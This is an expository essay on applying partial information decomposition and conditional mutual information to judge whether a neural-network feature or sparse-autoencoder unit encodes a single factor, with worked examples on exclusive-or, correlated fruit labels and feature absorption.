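# Partial information decomposition as a test of whether a feature encodes one variable

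## Features, factors and the four parts of mutual information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory. It divides the information that several variables together carry about another variable into what they have in common, what each one supplies alone, and what only the combination supplies. Williams and Beer (2010) proposed the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, a review by Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), describes how scientists have since applied it to brains, gene regulation and labour markets. PID may also be useful for studying artificial neural networks, where researchers often find a quantity that varies with the input and want to know whether it tracks one variable in the world or a blend of several.

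### What a feature is, and why one meaning is better than five

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, and each neuron has a numerical activation for each input. In the simplest sense, a feature is any quantity we can measure in the network, such as the activation of one neuron, a weighted sum of many activations, or the activation of a unit in a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to reconstruct the activations using a few active units from a large dictionary). A factor is a labelled variable in the data, such as the shape or colour of the object in a picture, or the topic of a paragraph. We call the feature F and the factors A and B.

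Many authors mean more than this by "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but advised against settling on a definition too early. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect its expression in the model. Definitions like these already tie each feature to some concept. A test of whether F tracks one thing should not assume the answer, so the plainest sense works better.

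A monosemantic feature responds to one concept, and a polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated ones. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a network does by its internal workings, strongly prefer monosemantic features, mostly because they make the network easier to analyze. If every neuron has one meaning, the weight between two neurons expresses a relation between two concepts (wheels are evidence for cars), and researchers can work out piece by piece how the network gets from pixels to an answer.

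In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons for curves and for dog heads in the image classifier InceptionV1. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it isn't responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

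How serious a problem polysemantic neurons are in current language models is less clear than it seemed a few years ago. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, so the account is roughly as compact as one built from sparse-autoencoder units. The neurons in such a compact account can still be polysemantic, though.

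Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined meaning more directly, with a test that scores how distinguishable a unit's activating examples are. They compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the units of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate one layer of the model. The neurons scored about as well as the transcoder units when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. The same neuron can therefore look monosemantic or polysemantic depending on whether the test includes its weaker activations. This matters for anything measured in bits, because mutual information averages over all inputs, including the many that barely activate the neuron.

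### Polysemanticity is the observation, superposition one explanation

People often confuse these two terms. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has a direction in activation space, and the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five inputs of varying importance in two dimensions. When the inputs were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each input was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, but rare inputs seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. Neurons in such a network will almost inevitably help represent several concepts.

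But neurons can be polysemantic even when there are no more concepts than neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two neurons. If each neuron stores one concept and the two concept directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts. The directions are still at right angles, no information is lost, and rotating back restores one concept per neuron. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that polysemantic neurons can form in networks with enough neurons for every concept, and they class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or the accidents of training.

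An information measure applied to one neuron might show that the neuron mixes two factors, but it won't show why.

### Entropy and mutual information, with coin flips

The decomposition rests on a few quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication; the definitions below follow Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

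H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2, each carrying log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so its entropy is 1 bit. Two independent fair coins have four outcomes of probability 1/4, each carrying 2 bits, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. The formula uses a logarithm so that the entropies of independent variables add.

Now let A and B be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1, and suppose that a neuron adds them: F = A + B. (Up to a constant scale, this is one of the two neurons in the rotated example.) F equals 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time, and 2 a quarter of the time, which gives

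H(F) = ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(F|A), is the uncertainty about F that remains on average once A is known. If A is 0, F is either 0 or 1 with equal chances; if A is 1, F is either 1 or 2. One bit remains either way. Mutual information is the drop from the first figure to the second:

I(F;A) = H(F) − H(F|A) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits.

B gives the same 0.5 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It also detects nonlinear relationships, which a correlation coefficient can miss.

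Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that B adds about F for somebody who already knows A:

I(F;B|A) = H(F|A) − H(F|A,B) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

This is twice what B provides alone. Knowing only B leaves two possible values of F, and knowing A as well is enough to compute the sum. Together the factors provide I(F;A,B) = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits, although each provides only 0.5 bits separately. The classical quantities do not break down the surplus half bit any further.

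### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

Williams and Beer treat one variable as the target, which the information is about, and the others as sources. Here F is the target, and A and B are the sources. The information I(F;A,B) then has four parts, or atoms. Redundancy, R, is information about F that is available from either source alone. The unique parts, U_A and U_B, are available only from A and only from B, respectively. Synergy, S, is available only from both sources together.

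Liardi and colleagues explain redundancy and synergy using the example of posting letters. If you post the same message in two envelopes, the recipient gets it redundantly. If you post an encrypted message in one envelope and the instructions for decrypting it in another, the recipient gets the message synergistically, because they can read it only when both have arrived.

Three equations connect the atoms to things one can measure:

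I(F;A) = R + U_A

I(F;B) = R + U_B

I(F;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

We can estimate the three mutual informations on the left-hand sides from data, which leaves three equations in four unknowns. Fixing R determines the other three: U_A = I(F;A) − R, U_B = I(F;B) − R, and S = I(F;A,B) − I(F;A) − I(F;B) + R.

For the adding neuron this works out as U_A = U_B = 0.5 − R and S = 0.5 + R. If no atom may be negative, R can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. At one end, each factor has half a bit to itself and there is half a bit of synergy. At the other end the unique parts vanish and the synergy is a full bit. These are very different descriptions of the same neuron and the equations permit both. PID therefore needs something that Shannon's theory doesn't contain, a formula for redundancy. Williams and Beer supplied one, but researchers still disagree about how to define it, and Liardi and colleagues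 count at least 19 approaches. (With three or more sources the number of atoms also grows very fast.)

In some cases the three equations are enough, provided again that no atom may be negative. Suppose that in some dataset half the objects are red squares and the other half are blue circles, so that colour and shape are the same fair bit. Let F copy that bit. All three mutual informations equal 1 bit. The first equation gives R + U_A = 1, which is already the total in the third, so U_B and S must both be zero. The second equation then gives R = 1, and the first gives U_A = 0. All the information is therefore redundant, which is the right answer because nobody could tell from this dataset whether F is a colour feature or a shape feature.

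The opposite case is exclusive-or, where A and B are independent fair bits again and F is 1 exactly when they differ.

| A | B | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing A alone leaves both values of F equally likely, so I(F;A) = 0, and likewise I(F;B) = 0. Knowing both A and B determines F, so I(F;A,B) = 1 bit. Because I(F;A) and I(F;B) are both zero, R, U_A and U_B must also be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

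A feature that carries two factors jointly is easy to miss if it encodes their exclusive-or. Suppose a neuron fires when an object is red or square but not both, and the two properties are independent and each holds half the time. A researcher who compared the neuron with colour alone and then with shape alone would find no mutual information either time and might well discard it as noise, even though the two labels together predict its firing perfectly.

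### What the difference between redundancy and synergy conceals

Before 2010 the usual summary of how three variables interact was a single number, interaction information, which goes back to work by McGill in 1954. One can get it, up to a sign, by adding the first two equations and subtracting the third. The unique parts cancel, along with one of the two copies of R:

I(F;A) + I(F;B) − I(F;A,B) = R − S

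This needs no formula for redundancy, which is an advantage. The identical sources score +1, exclusive-or scores −1, and the adding neuron scores −0.5. A positive number means that there is more redundancy than synergy, and a negative number means the reverse, but both can be present in either case.

Williams and Beer made this complaint with a small example, which can be restated in terms of features. Suppose three situations are equally likely: A is present, B is present, or neither is, and F takes a different value in each. Each factor alone provides 0.92 bits about F, and the two together provide 1.58. The sum of the individual amounts minus the joint amount is therefore about +0.25 bits, which looks like mild redundancy. By Williams and Beer's measure, however, the system has 0.58 bits of redundancy and 0.33 bits of synergy, because it takes both factors to establish that neither is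 present. In another of their examples, redundancy and synergy are both half a bit, so the difference is exactly zero.

A larger example uses three independent fair bits, C, X and Y. Let A be the pair (C, X), let B be the pair (C, Y), and let F consist of C and the exclusive-or of X and Y. A alone determines C but gives no information about the exclusive-or, so I(F;A) = 1, and likewise I(F;B) = 1. Together, A and B determine F, so I(F;A,B) = 2. The difference I(F;A) + I(F;B) − I(F;A,B) is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. On the natural reading, there is one bit of redundancy (C) and one bit of synergy (the exclusive-or), and they cancel in the difference.

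A feature that records two independent fair bits A and B side by side also has I(F;A) = 1, I(F;B) = 1 and I(F;A,B) = 2. Here the natural reading is one unique bit from each source, with no redundancy or synergy. Since all three mutual informations are the same for both features, no formula that uses only those three numbers can distinguish them.

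## Stating the question: what is the target and what are the sources

So far the feature F has been the target and the factors A and B have been the sources. We can also make a factor the target and use F and another feature G as the sources. The three equations keep the same form, but the atoms mean something different. With F as the target, they describe how much of the feature's content comes from A alone, from B alone, from either, or only from the two in combination. With A as the target, they describe how much of the factor the network carries in F alone, in G alone, in both, or only in the pair together.

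Researchers have used both arrangements, and others. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, take a factor as the target and use one unit of an image model and all the remaining units as the two sources. They base a score called UniBound on the result. Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, take a neuron's output as the target. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, use neurons in one layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target. They call a neuron "synergistic" if it is informative about the next layer in combination with its neighbours, but such a neuron might still track a single factor.

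The atoms can change when we swap the target with a source, even though the three variables stay the same. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) worked out how in *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables*. Both I(F;A) and I(F;A|B) are symmetric in F and A, so swapping F and A doesn't change them. I(F;A) is the sum of redundancy and A's unique part, and I(F;A|B) is the sum of that unique part and synergy. So if the swap lowers redundancy by some amount, it must raise the unique part and lower synergy by the same amount.

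For the adding neuron, F = A + B, redundancy could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5 bits when F was the target. This ambiguity disappears when A is the target and F and B are the sources. B alone gives no information about A, so redundancy must be zero. F then has half a bit of unique information about A, and the other half bit is synergy. Pica and colleagues also warn that none of this implies causation, so calling F the target doesn't mean that A and B produce it.

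### Modularity and compactness

Researchers working on disentangled representations were asking both questions before anyone applied PID to them. They try to train networks whose units correspond to separate factors in the data, so they needed to define success. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call a representation modular if each unit conveys information about at most one factor, and compact if only one unit, or a few, carry a given factor. A third property, explicitness, means that a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the factor from the units. Modularity concerns what a feature contains, so the feature is the target, whereas compactness concerns where a factor is encoded, so the factor is the target.

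The same ideas go by several names. Ridgeway and Mozer note that Eastwood and Williams independently arrived at essentially the same three criteria. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) equate Eastwood and Williams's "disentanglement" with modularity, their "completeness" with compactness and their "informativeness" with explicitness. Confusingly, many authors also use "disentanglement" for all three criteria together. For sparse autoencoders, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use the terms monosemanticity (one concept per unit) and non-redundancy (one unit per concept).

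Whether a feature encodes one variable is a question about modularity. Ridgeway and Mozer think compactness is optional, and give the orientation of an object as an example. A single number from 0° to 360° is compact but puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale, whereas two units holding the sine and cosine keep neighbouring angles close together. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) likewise treats modularity and explicitness as the defining properties of disentanglement.

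### A pure feature with no unique information, and a mixed one with plenty

If the target is a factor and the sources are features, a feature's unique information does not measure its purity. A feature that has information about shape which no other feature has does not necessarily encode only shape.

Let A and B be independent fair bits, let F = A, and let G be a second feature that duplicates F exactly. With F as the target and A and B as the sources, I(F;A) = 1, I(F;B) = 0 and I(F;A,B) = 1. Because I(F;B) = 0, both R and U_B are zero, which leaves U_A = 1 and S = 0, so F is as pure as a feature can be. With A as the target and F and G as the sources, all three mutual informations equal 1 bit. That bit is entirely redundant, so F has no unique information about A. Deleting G would raise F's unique information to 1 bit without changing F.

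Near-duplicate units occur in practice. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found more redundancy among the units that account for the largest share of the activation. Carbonneau and colleagues tested existing scores on artificial representations that store each factor in two or four identical units. One score, the mutual information gap, is the information that the best unit has about a factor minus the information that the second-best unit has. It was 0 for both two and four copies. A method that trains random forests to predict the factors gave the maximum modularity score of 1.0 in both cases, while its compactness score fell from 0.7 with two copies to 0.4 with four. The gap of zero correctly indicates a lack of compactness, but someone who mistook it for a measure of purity would discard pure features.

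For the opposite error, let F record both A and B, with a different activation for each of the four combinations, and let G be unrelated noise. With A as the target, I(A;F) = 1, I(A;G) = 0 and I(A;F,G) = 1, so F has one bit of unique information about A, and likewise about B. Both values are the highest possible, even though F encodes both variables. With F as the target, I(F;A) = 1 and I(F;A,B) = 2, so U_B + S = 1 whatever the redundancy is, which means B contributes a full bit beyond what A supplies. Carbonneau and colleagues describe this case too, noting that a representation can be perfectly compact while one unit holds two factors, provided that some other unit holds none.

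### The same feature under another list of factors

The feature should therefore be the target, but we also have to specify which factors are the sources. Let A and B again be independent fair bits, and let F = B. If the sources are A and B, F is pure, with U_B = 1. Now suppose we replace B in the list of sources with C, the exclusive-or of A and B.

| A | B (= F) | C = A xor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
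| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network and the data have not changed. F is 1 exactly when A and C differ, so it is the exclusive-or of the two listed factors, and its one bit of information is all synergy.

The probabilities don't show that C is an artificial variable that nobody would list, though it may be. A and C are independent fair bits, just as A and B are, and B is the exclusive-or of A and C just as C is the exclusive-or of A and B. *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* (Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an old philosophical example. In it, a language has the word "grue" for things that are green by day and blue by night, and "bleen" for the reverse. To work out from these words whether a thing looks green now, you also need to know whether it is day or night, so a colour that is simple in English is an exclusive-or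 of word and time of day in that language. But if its speakers have to avoid a poisonous grue jellyfish and can ignore a harmless bleen one, English is the clumsier language, because they would need both the colour and the time of day to tell the two apart.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version for continuous factors. There are infinitely many ways to scramble two or more independent factors into a new set that has exactly the same distribution but in which every new factor depends on every old one. Both sets can generate the same data with the same probabilities. A unit that is pure with respect to one set is mixed with respect to the other, and nobody can tell from unlabelled data alone which set is the real one. Real data may still have structure that favours one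 set, so Locatello and colleagues don't conclude that the search for factors is hopeless. They want researchers to state the assumptions that identify that set.

### Is a red car one thing or two?

Ordinary concepts raise the same problem as the contrived example of exclusive-or. For example, a neuron might fire only for red cars. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the prevailing view in linguistics and cognitive science that a concept like "gray car" is a composite whose meaning follows predictably from its parts. But a dealer who stocks red cars may well think of them as one kind of thing.

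Let "red" and "car" be independent, each true half the time, so that F is 1 for a quarter of the inputs and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If "red car" is a factor on the list, it accounts for all 0.81 bits and F is pure. If the list has "red" and "car" instead, each alone provides 0.31 bits and the two together provide 0.81. Synergy is then between 0.19 and 0.5 bits, depending on the redundancy, and F counts as mixed. Yet few interpretability researchers would call the neuron polysemantic, because everything that activates it is a red car. A mixed feature can therefore be a sensible conjunction like this one or a jumble like the neuron for cats and car fronts.

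The factors can also be narrower than the feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) considers bird pictures with labels such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". A unit that detects only yellow could match all three labels and look polysemantic because there is no label for yellow itself.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on using the network itself to determine which variables to use. In its illustration, the data contain three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder might learn six units, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine units, one for each combination, and needs only one. Training rewards having few active units, so it favours the composites.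 In autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a unit for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The paper recommends choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful. Suppose you see a tree by a sidewalk every day and coin the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort, but when you see a tree on its own, you need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better when the situations are varied enough. Peng and colleagues prove that if a model's activations are sums of a few features from a large set, larger autoencoders with suitable sparsity should keep the common features and add rarer ones. In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 units had matches in every larger size, up to 131,072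 units.

This is decent evidence that some lists of features fit a network better than others. But the red-car neuron is still ambiguous, because the theory allows a broad feature and its narrower versions to coexist, so "car" and "red car" could both be on the list. The method also can't separate two features that always occur together.

### Ways to fix the list

The cleanest option is to use the known generative factors. In some image datasets, a program draws each picture from a few settings, such as shape, size and position, so every label is exact and the experimenter can make the factors independent. But the network isn't given the settings. Locatello and colleagues proved that other settings could have produced the same pictures, so a network that organises the pictures differently isn't wrong. Photographs and text don't come with such settings. Carbonneau and colleagues point out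 that even speech experts lack a complete set of the factors that make a voice recognisable.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, suggest choosing variables by looking at how the world can change. In their example, an object moves around a grid and changes colour. They regard position and colour as the natural division, but admit that divisions mixing the two are possible. An agent might discover the natural division by acting on the world and watching what stays the same. This approach also rules out some lists of variables that sound reasonable. For example, the result of rotations about three axes depends on their order, so no representation can keep them in three independent parts.

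Human concepts are the obvious choice for explaining the network to people, but the network may use others. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are coherent and reusable inside a network but have no natural human description. A feature that tracks one of these could look like a mixture of several familiar concepts. People also have concepts at many levels of detail. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) gets one explanation of a neuron in a bird classifier from a vocabulary of shapes, colours and species, and another from a vocabulary of body parts. The best-scoring explanation draws on all the levels.

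One can also list the variables that a task needs. An engineer who wants to remove colour from a classifier without disturbing shape has good reason to list colour and shape, whatever else the network represents. The result then holds only for that task. If a task does not need colour and the engineer leaves it out, a feature that encodes both shape and colour will look like a pure shape feature.

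It can also be unclear which factors a task requires. Ver Steeg and colleagues trained networks on images of 149 handwritten three-letter words, out of 512 possible combinations of the letters. One factor per word would cover the training images. They prefer factors for the letters, because a network that represents letters should be able to handle words that weren't in its training set. The right set of factors therefore depends on whether the network will be given new words.

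I don't think any of these arguments wins outright.

### What to write down before measuring

The answer depends on these choices, so researchers should record them before they see any results. They should define the feature exactly, stating whether it is a neuron or a direction across many neurons, and whether they use its full activation or only whether it is active. They should list every factor and its possible values, so that a reader can see whether "red car" is on the list. They should also state what the target and sources are. If the question is whether the feature encodes one variable, the feature should be the target.

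The data distribution matters just as much. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, where type and colour are different concepts but are correlated in practice. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of bananas and strawberries, that half the fruit is yellow and half red, and that colour agrees with type 90% of the time. If a feature F copies type exactly, colour alone provides 0.53 bits about F. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) points out that a unit identical to one factor violates modularity, as Ridgeway and Mozer define it, whenever that factor shares information with another. PID still attributes 0.47 bits uniquely to type, with 0.53 bits redundant and none unique to colour. If the experimenter rebalances the dataset so that colour and type are independent, the same feature has one bit unique to type and no redundancy.

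## What ordinary mutual information already settles

The three mutual informations don't determine all four atoms, but we don't need to know each atom separately to find out whether a feature encodes one variable. The sum of two atoms is enough, and we can calculate it from the mutual informations.

### The conditional test

Suppose A is the factor that F seems to track, and we want to know whether B contributes anything beyond it. The relevant quantity is I(F;B|A), which equals the joint information minus what A provides alone. Writing both in terms of the atoms gives

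I(F;B|A) = I(F;A,B) − I(F;A) = (R + U_A + U_B + S) − (R + U_A) = U_B + S.

Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, derived this identity and explained that conditioning on A removes the redundancy but adds the synergy. Because R cancels, the sum is the same whichever redundancy formula is used. *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition* (2024), for instance, starts from a new definition of unique information, but its unique information and synergy still add up to the conditional mutual information.

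I(F;B|A) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when B adds no information about F once we know A. In that case, U_B and S must both be zero if atoms can't be negative. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) argue in *Quantifying unique information* that we can read the atoms as amounts of information only if none is negative. If a measure allows negative atoms, U_B and S could instead cancel each other, but B would still add nothing in total.

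With more than two factors, B should stand for all the others together. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) calls a unit pure if, once its own factor is known, the remaining factors jointly provide no further information about the unit. Testing the remaining factors one at a time can miss information that they provide only jointly. If F records A along with the exclusive-or of two other factors, neither of them alone adds information about F beyond what A provides, but together they add one bit.

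### A neuron for two rare things

Suppose a neuron, like the one for cat faces and car fronts, fires if A or B is present, and each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. The neuron fires on 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of inputs, so the entropy of F, the variable for whether it fires, is 0.141 bits. A and B together determine F, so I(F;A,B) is also 0.141 bits.

If A is present, F is certain to be 1. If A is absent, F is 1 exactly when B is present, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty. A is absent 99% of the time, so H(F|A) = 0.99 × 0.081 = 0.080 bits. Therefore

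I(F;A) = 0.141 − 0.080 = 0.061 bits

I(F;B|A) = 0.080 − 0 = 0.080 bits.

The neuron fails the test. The amounts look tiny only because it is nearly always silent, so a fraction is easier to interpret than a number of bits:

share = I(F;B|A) / I(F;A,B) = 0.080 / 0.141 = 57%.

This is the share of the explained information that A doesn't provide. It is 0% for a pure feature, 50% for a feature that records two independent fair bits side by side, 67% for the adding neuron and 100% for exclusive-or. If it isn't obvious which factor F tracks, one can compute the share with each factor in the role of A and take the lower value. The share is undefined when I(F;A,B) is zero, so a dead neuron doesn't count as pure.

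Estimates of the share from finite data tend to come out above zero even for pure features, and Wibral and colleagues recommend comparing them with surrogate data, made for example by shuffling the values of B among inputs that have the same value of A. But this comparison only tests whether the share differs from zero, and with enough data it will detect even a trace of a second meaning. We also need to decide how large a second meaning can be before we stop calling the feature pure.

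It helps to translate the share into activations. In the table, A is still present on 1% of inputs while B becomes rarer.

| B is present on | Activations due to B alone | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 50% | 57% |
| 0.1% of inputs | 9% | 13% |
| 0.01% of inputs | 1% | 1.8% |

With a cut-off of 10%, a neuron could pass even if about one in fifteen of its activations had a second meaning. That seems fine for giving the neuron a rough label but too lax for using it as an alarm for A. No single cut-off will suit both purposes, so researchers should publish the share along with their verdict.

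### Correlated factors

In the fruit dataset, F copies the type of fruit, and colour alone provides 0.53 bits about F because it agrees with type 90% of the time. Type fully determines F, so I(F;colour|type) = 0 and those 0.53 bits don't count against F in the conditional test. Conditioning on colour instead gives I(F;type|colour) = 0.47 bits, so F isn't a pure colour feature.

Almudévar and Ortega tested a closely related score, "minimality", on correlated factors. Minimality is I(F;A)/H(F), where A is the factor that gives the highest value. They built units that mixed four five-valued factors to a chosen degree, and varied how strongly the factors depended on one another. When each unit encoded only its own factor, minimality was 1 at every level of dependence, but the mutual information gap and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score fell below their maximum when dependence was strongest.

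*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) allows for correlation in another way. In networks that predict labels by way of named concepts, it counts a concept's representation as leaking if it has more information about another concept than the true label of its own concept has. In our notation, F leaks if I(F;B) > I(A;B). The fruit feature passes, since both sides equal 0.53 bits. A rule that compares F with B alone can't detect synergy, so exclusive-or passes too. With independent fair bits, both sides are zero, although I(F;B|A) is a full bit.

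Correlation makes the conditional test too lenient. Suppose a feature records both type and colour. Its share is 50% if the two are independent, 32% if they agree 90% of the time, and only 7.5% if they agree 99% of the time. Almudévar and Ortega consider this the right behaviour, because what the unit encodes about colour is then mostly information about type. That is reasonable as a description of the dataset, but the feature still responds to colour, and showing the network a yellow strawberry would reveal this. It is better to collect more yellow strawberries, if possible, before running the test.

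### Dogs and animals

The test can fail completely when one factor determines another. Let A be the kind of thing in a picture (dog, cat, car and so on) and let B be whether it is an animal. A fixes B, so I(F;B|A) is zero for every possible feature. A neuron that fires for dogs and cars would pass as a pure "kind of thing" feature, and so would one that fires for all animals. If each picture's filename were a factor, every feature would pass as a pure filename feature. A zero is informative only if B still varies among inputs with the same A, so researchers should check that H(B|A) is well above zero.

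Ordinary training can produce such broad units. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) shows that when a sparse autoencoder's penalty on active units is high enough, coding only the parent concept (fruit) gives a lower training loss than coding only its children (apple, banana and pear). A unit for fruit in general would count as pure if "kind of fruit or other object" were on the list.

Yes-or-no labels cause less trouble. "Dog" implies "animal", but something that isn't a dog may or may not be an animal, so the "animal" label can still add information. A clean dog detector passes the test when we condition on "dog" and fails when we condition on "animal", as it should.

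But sparse autoencoders often don't learn clean detectors for nested concepts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a small one on artificial data in which a parent concept was present in 25% of inputs and its child in 5%, always together with the parent. One unit learned to fire for the parent except when the child was present. Another fired for the child and added both concepts' directions to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it requires one active unit instead of two whenever the child appears.

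The share is misleading for both units. For the parent unit, H(F) = 0.72 bits and I(F;child|parent) = 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18 bits, so the share is 25% and the unit looks mixed, even though only instances of the parent concept activate it. The child unit has a share of zero and looks pure, although it represents both concepts.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. A unit that fired for most words starting with S didn't fire for "short", but a separate "short" unit did. Switching off the "short" unit greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and this effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" direction from that unit. The conditional test can't detect from the unit's activations that it encodes both "short" and "starts with S", because "short" always starts with S. Absorption occurred in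 every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, so nested factors call for more caution than merely correlated ones.

### What the list leaves out

The listed factors need not explain everything about F. The entropy of F divides into an explained part and a leftover:

H(F) = I(F;A,B) + H(F|A,B)

Blümel and colleagues split a neuron's entropy into the four atoms and this residual. In their networks the neurons fire partly at random during training, so some of the residual is chance. Most trained networks are deterministic when we record from them, so the input fixes F, and any leftover entropy reflects something about the input that isn't on the list.

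Suppose nobody thought of B when listing factors for the neuron for two rare things, so the list contains only A and an irrelevant factor D. Then I(F;D|A) = 0, the share is 0%, and the neuron passes. The only sign of a problem is that H(F|A,D) is 0.080 bits, or 57% of the neuron's entropy. The share excludes this entropy because its denominator includes only what the listed factors explain.

Correlation can make the wrong verdict look even more convincing. If the fruit researcher lists colour but forgets type, the type feature F shares 0.53 bits with colour, and nothing else on the list adds any information. F then looks like a pure colour feature with 0.47 bits unexplained.

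Minimality responds to unlisted factors because its denominator is the whole entropy of F. In a second experiment, Almudévar and Ortega added increasing amounts of an unrelated variable to each unit, and only minimality fell among the scores they compared. Minimality also requires no labels for that variable, and such labels are rarely available.

The drawback is that any variation the variable doesn't explain counts against the feature. Suppose half the pictures show a dog, and a dog detector fires only on those, at one of four equally likely strengths depending on the dog's size. The detector's entropy is 2 bits, of which "dog" explains 1, so its minimality is only 0.5. Some people would call it a dog feature with a graded response, and others would say it encodes two factors. Adding size to the list would at least show where the second bit comes from.

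Work on concept bottleneck models, which are meant to make predictions only through a fixed set of concepts, deals with the same problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes leakage as information in the representation from outside the concept set, and warns that it makes the model harder to interpret and control. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much the model's graded concept scores help predict the final label when the yes-or-no concepts are already known. The same can be done for a single feature F and an outcome Y using I(Y;F|A,B), the information F provides about Y beyond A and B. When this is zero, a large leftover may not matter for predicting Y from F, though it could still matter for something else.

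### Bounds on the atoms

The conditional test gives the sum of U_B and S but not the two separately. For that we would need R, and the three mutual informations only confine it to a range. If no atom may be negative, then U_A = I(F;A) − R and U_B = I(F;B) − R mean that R can't exceed either I(F;A) or I(F;B). Synergy, S = I(F;A,B) − I(F;A) − I(F;B) + R, gives a lower limit. Together,

max(0, I(F;A) + I(F;B) − I(F;A,B)) ≤ R ≤ min(I(F;A), I(F;B)).

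Putting the two ends into the equations for the other atoms gives their ranges. Tokui and Sato derived these bounds with a factor as the target, and their UniBound score uses one of them, but the algebra is the same with the feature as the target. For the neuron for two rare things, I(F;A) = I(F;B) = 0.061 and I(F;A,B) = 0.141, which gives the ranges below.

| Atom | Lowest (bits) | Highest (bits) |
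|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, R | 0 | 0.061 |
| Unique to A, U_A | 0 | 0.061 |
| Unique to B, U_B | 0 | 0.061 |
| Synergy, S | 0.019 | 0.080 |

The atoms can't vary independently within these ranges. If redundancy is zero, each factor provides 0.061 bits of unique information and synergy is 0.019 bits. If redundancy is at its maximum, the unique information is zero and synergy is 0.080 bits. So every non-negative PID gives this neuron some synergy, between 14% and 57% of the total information.

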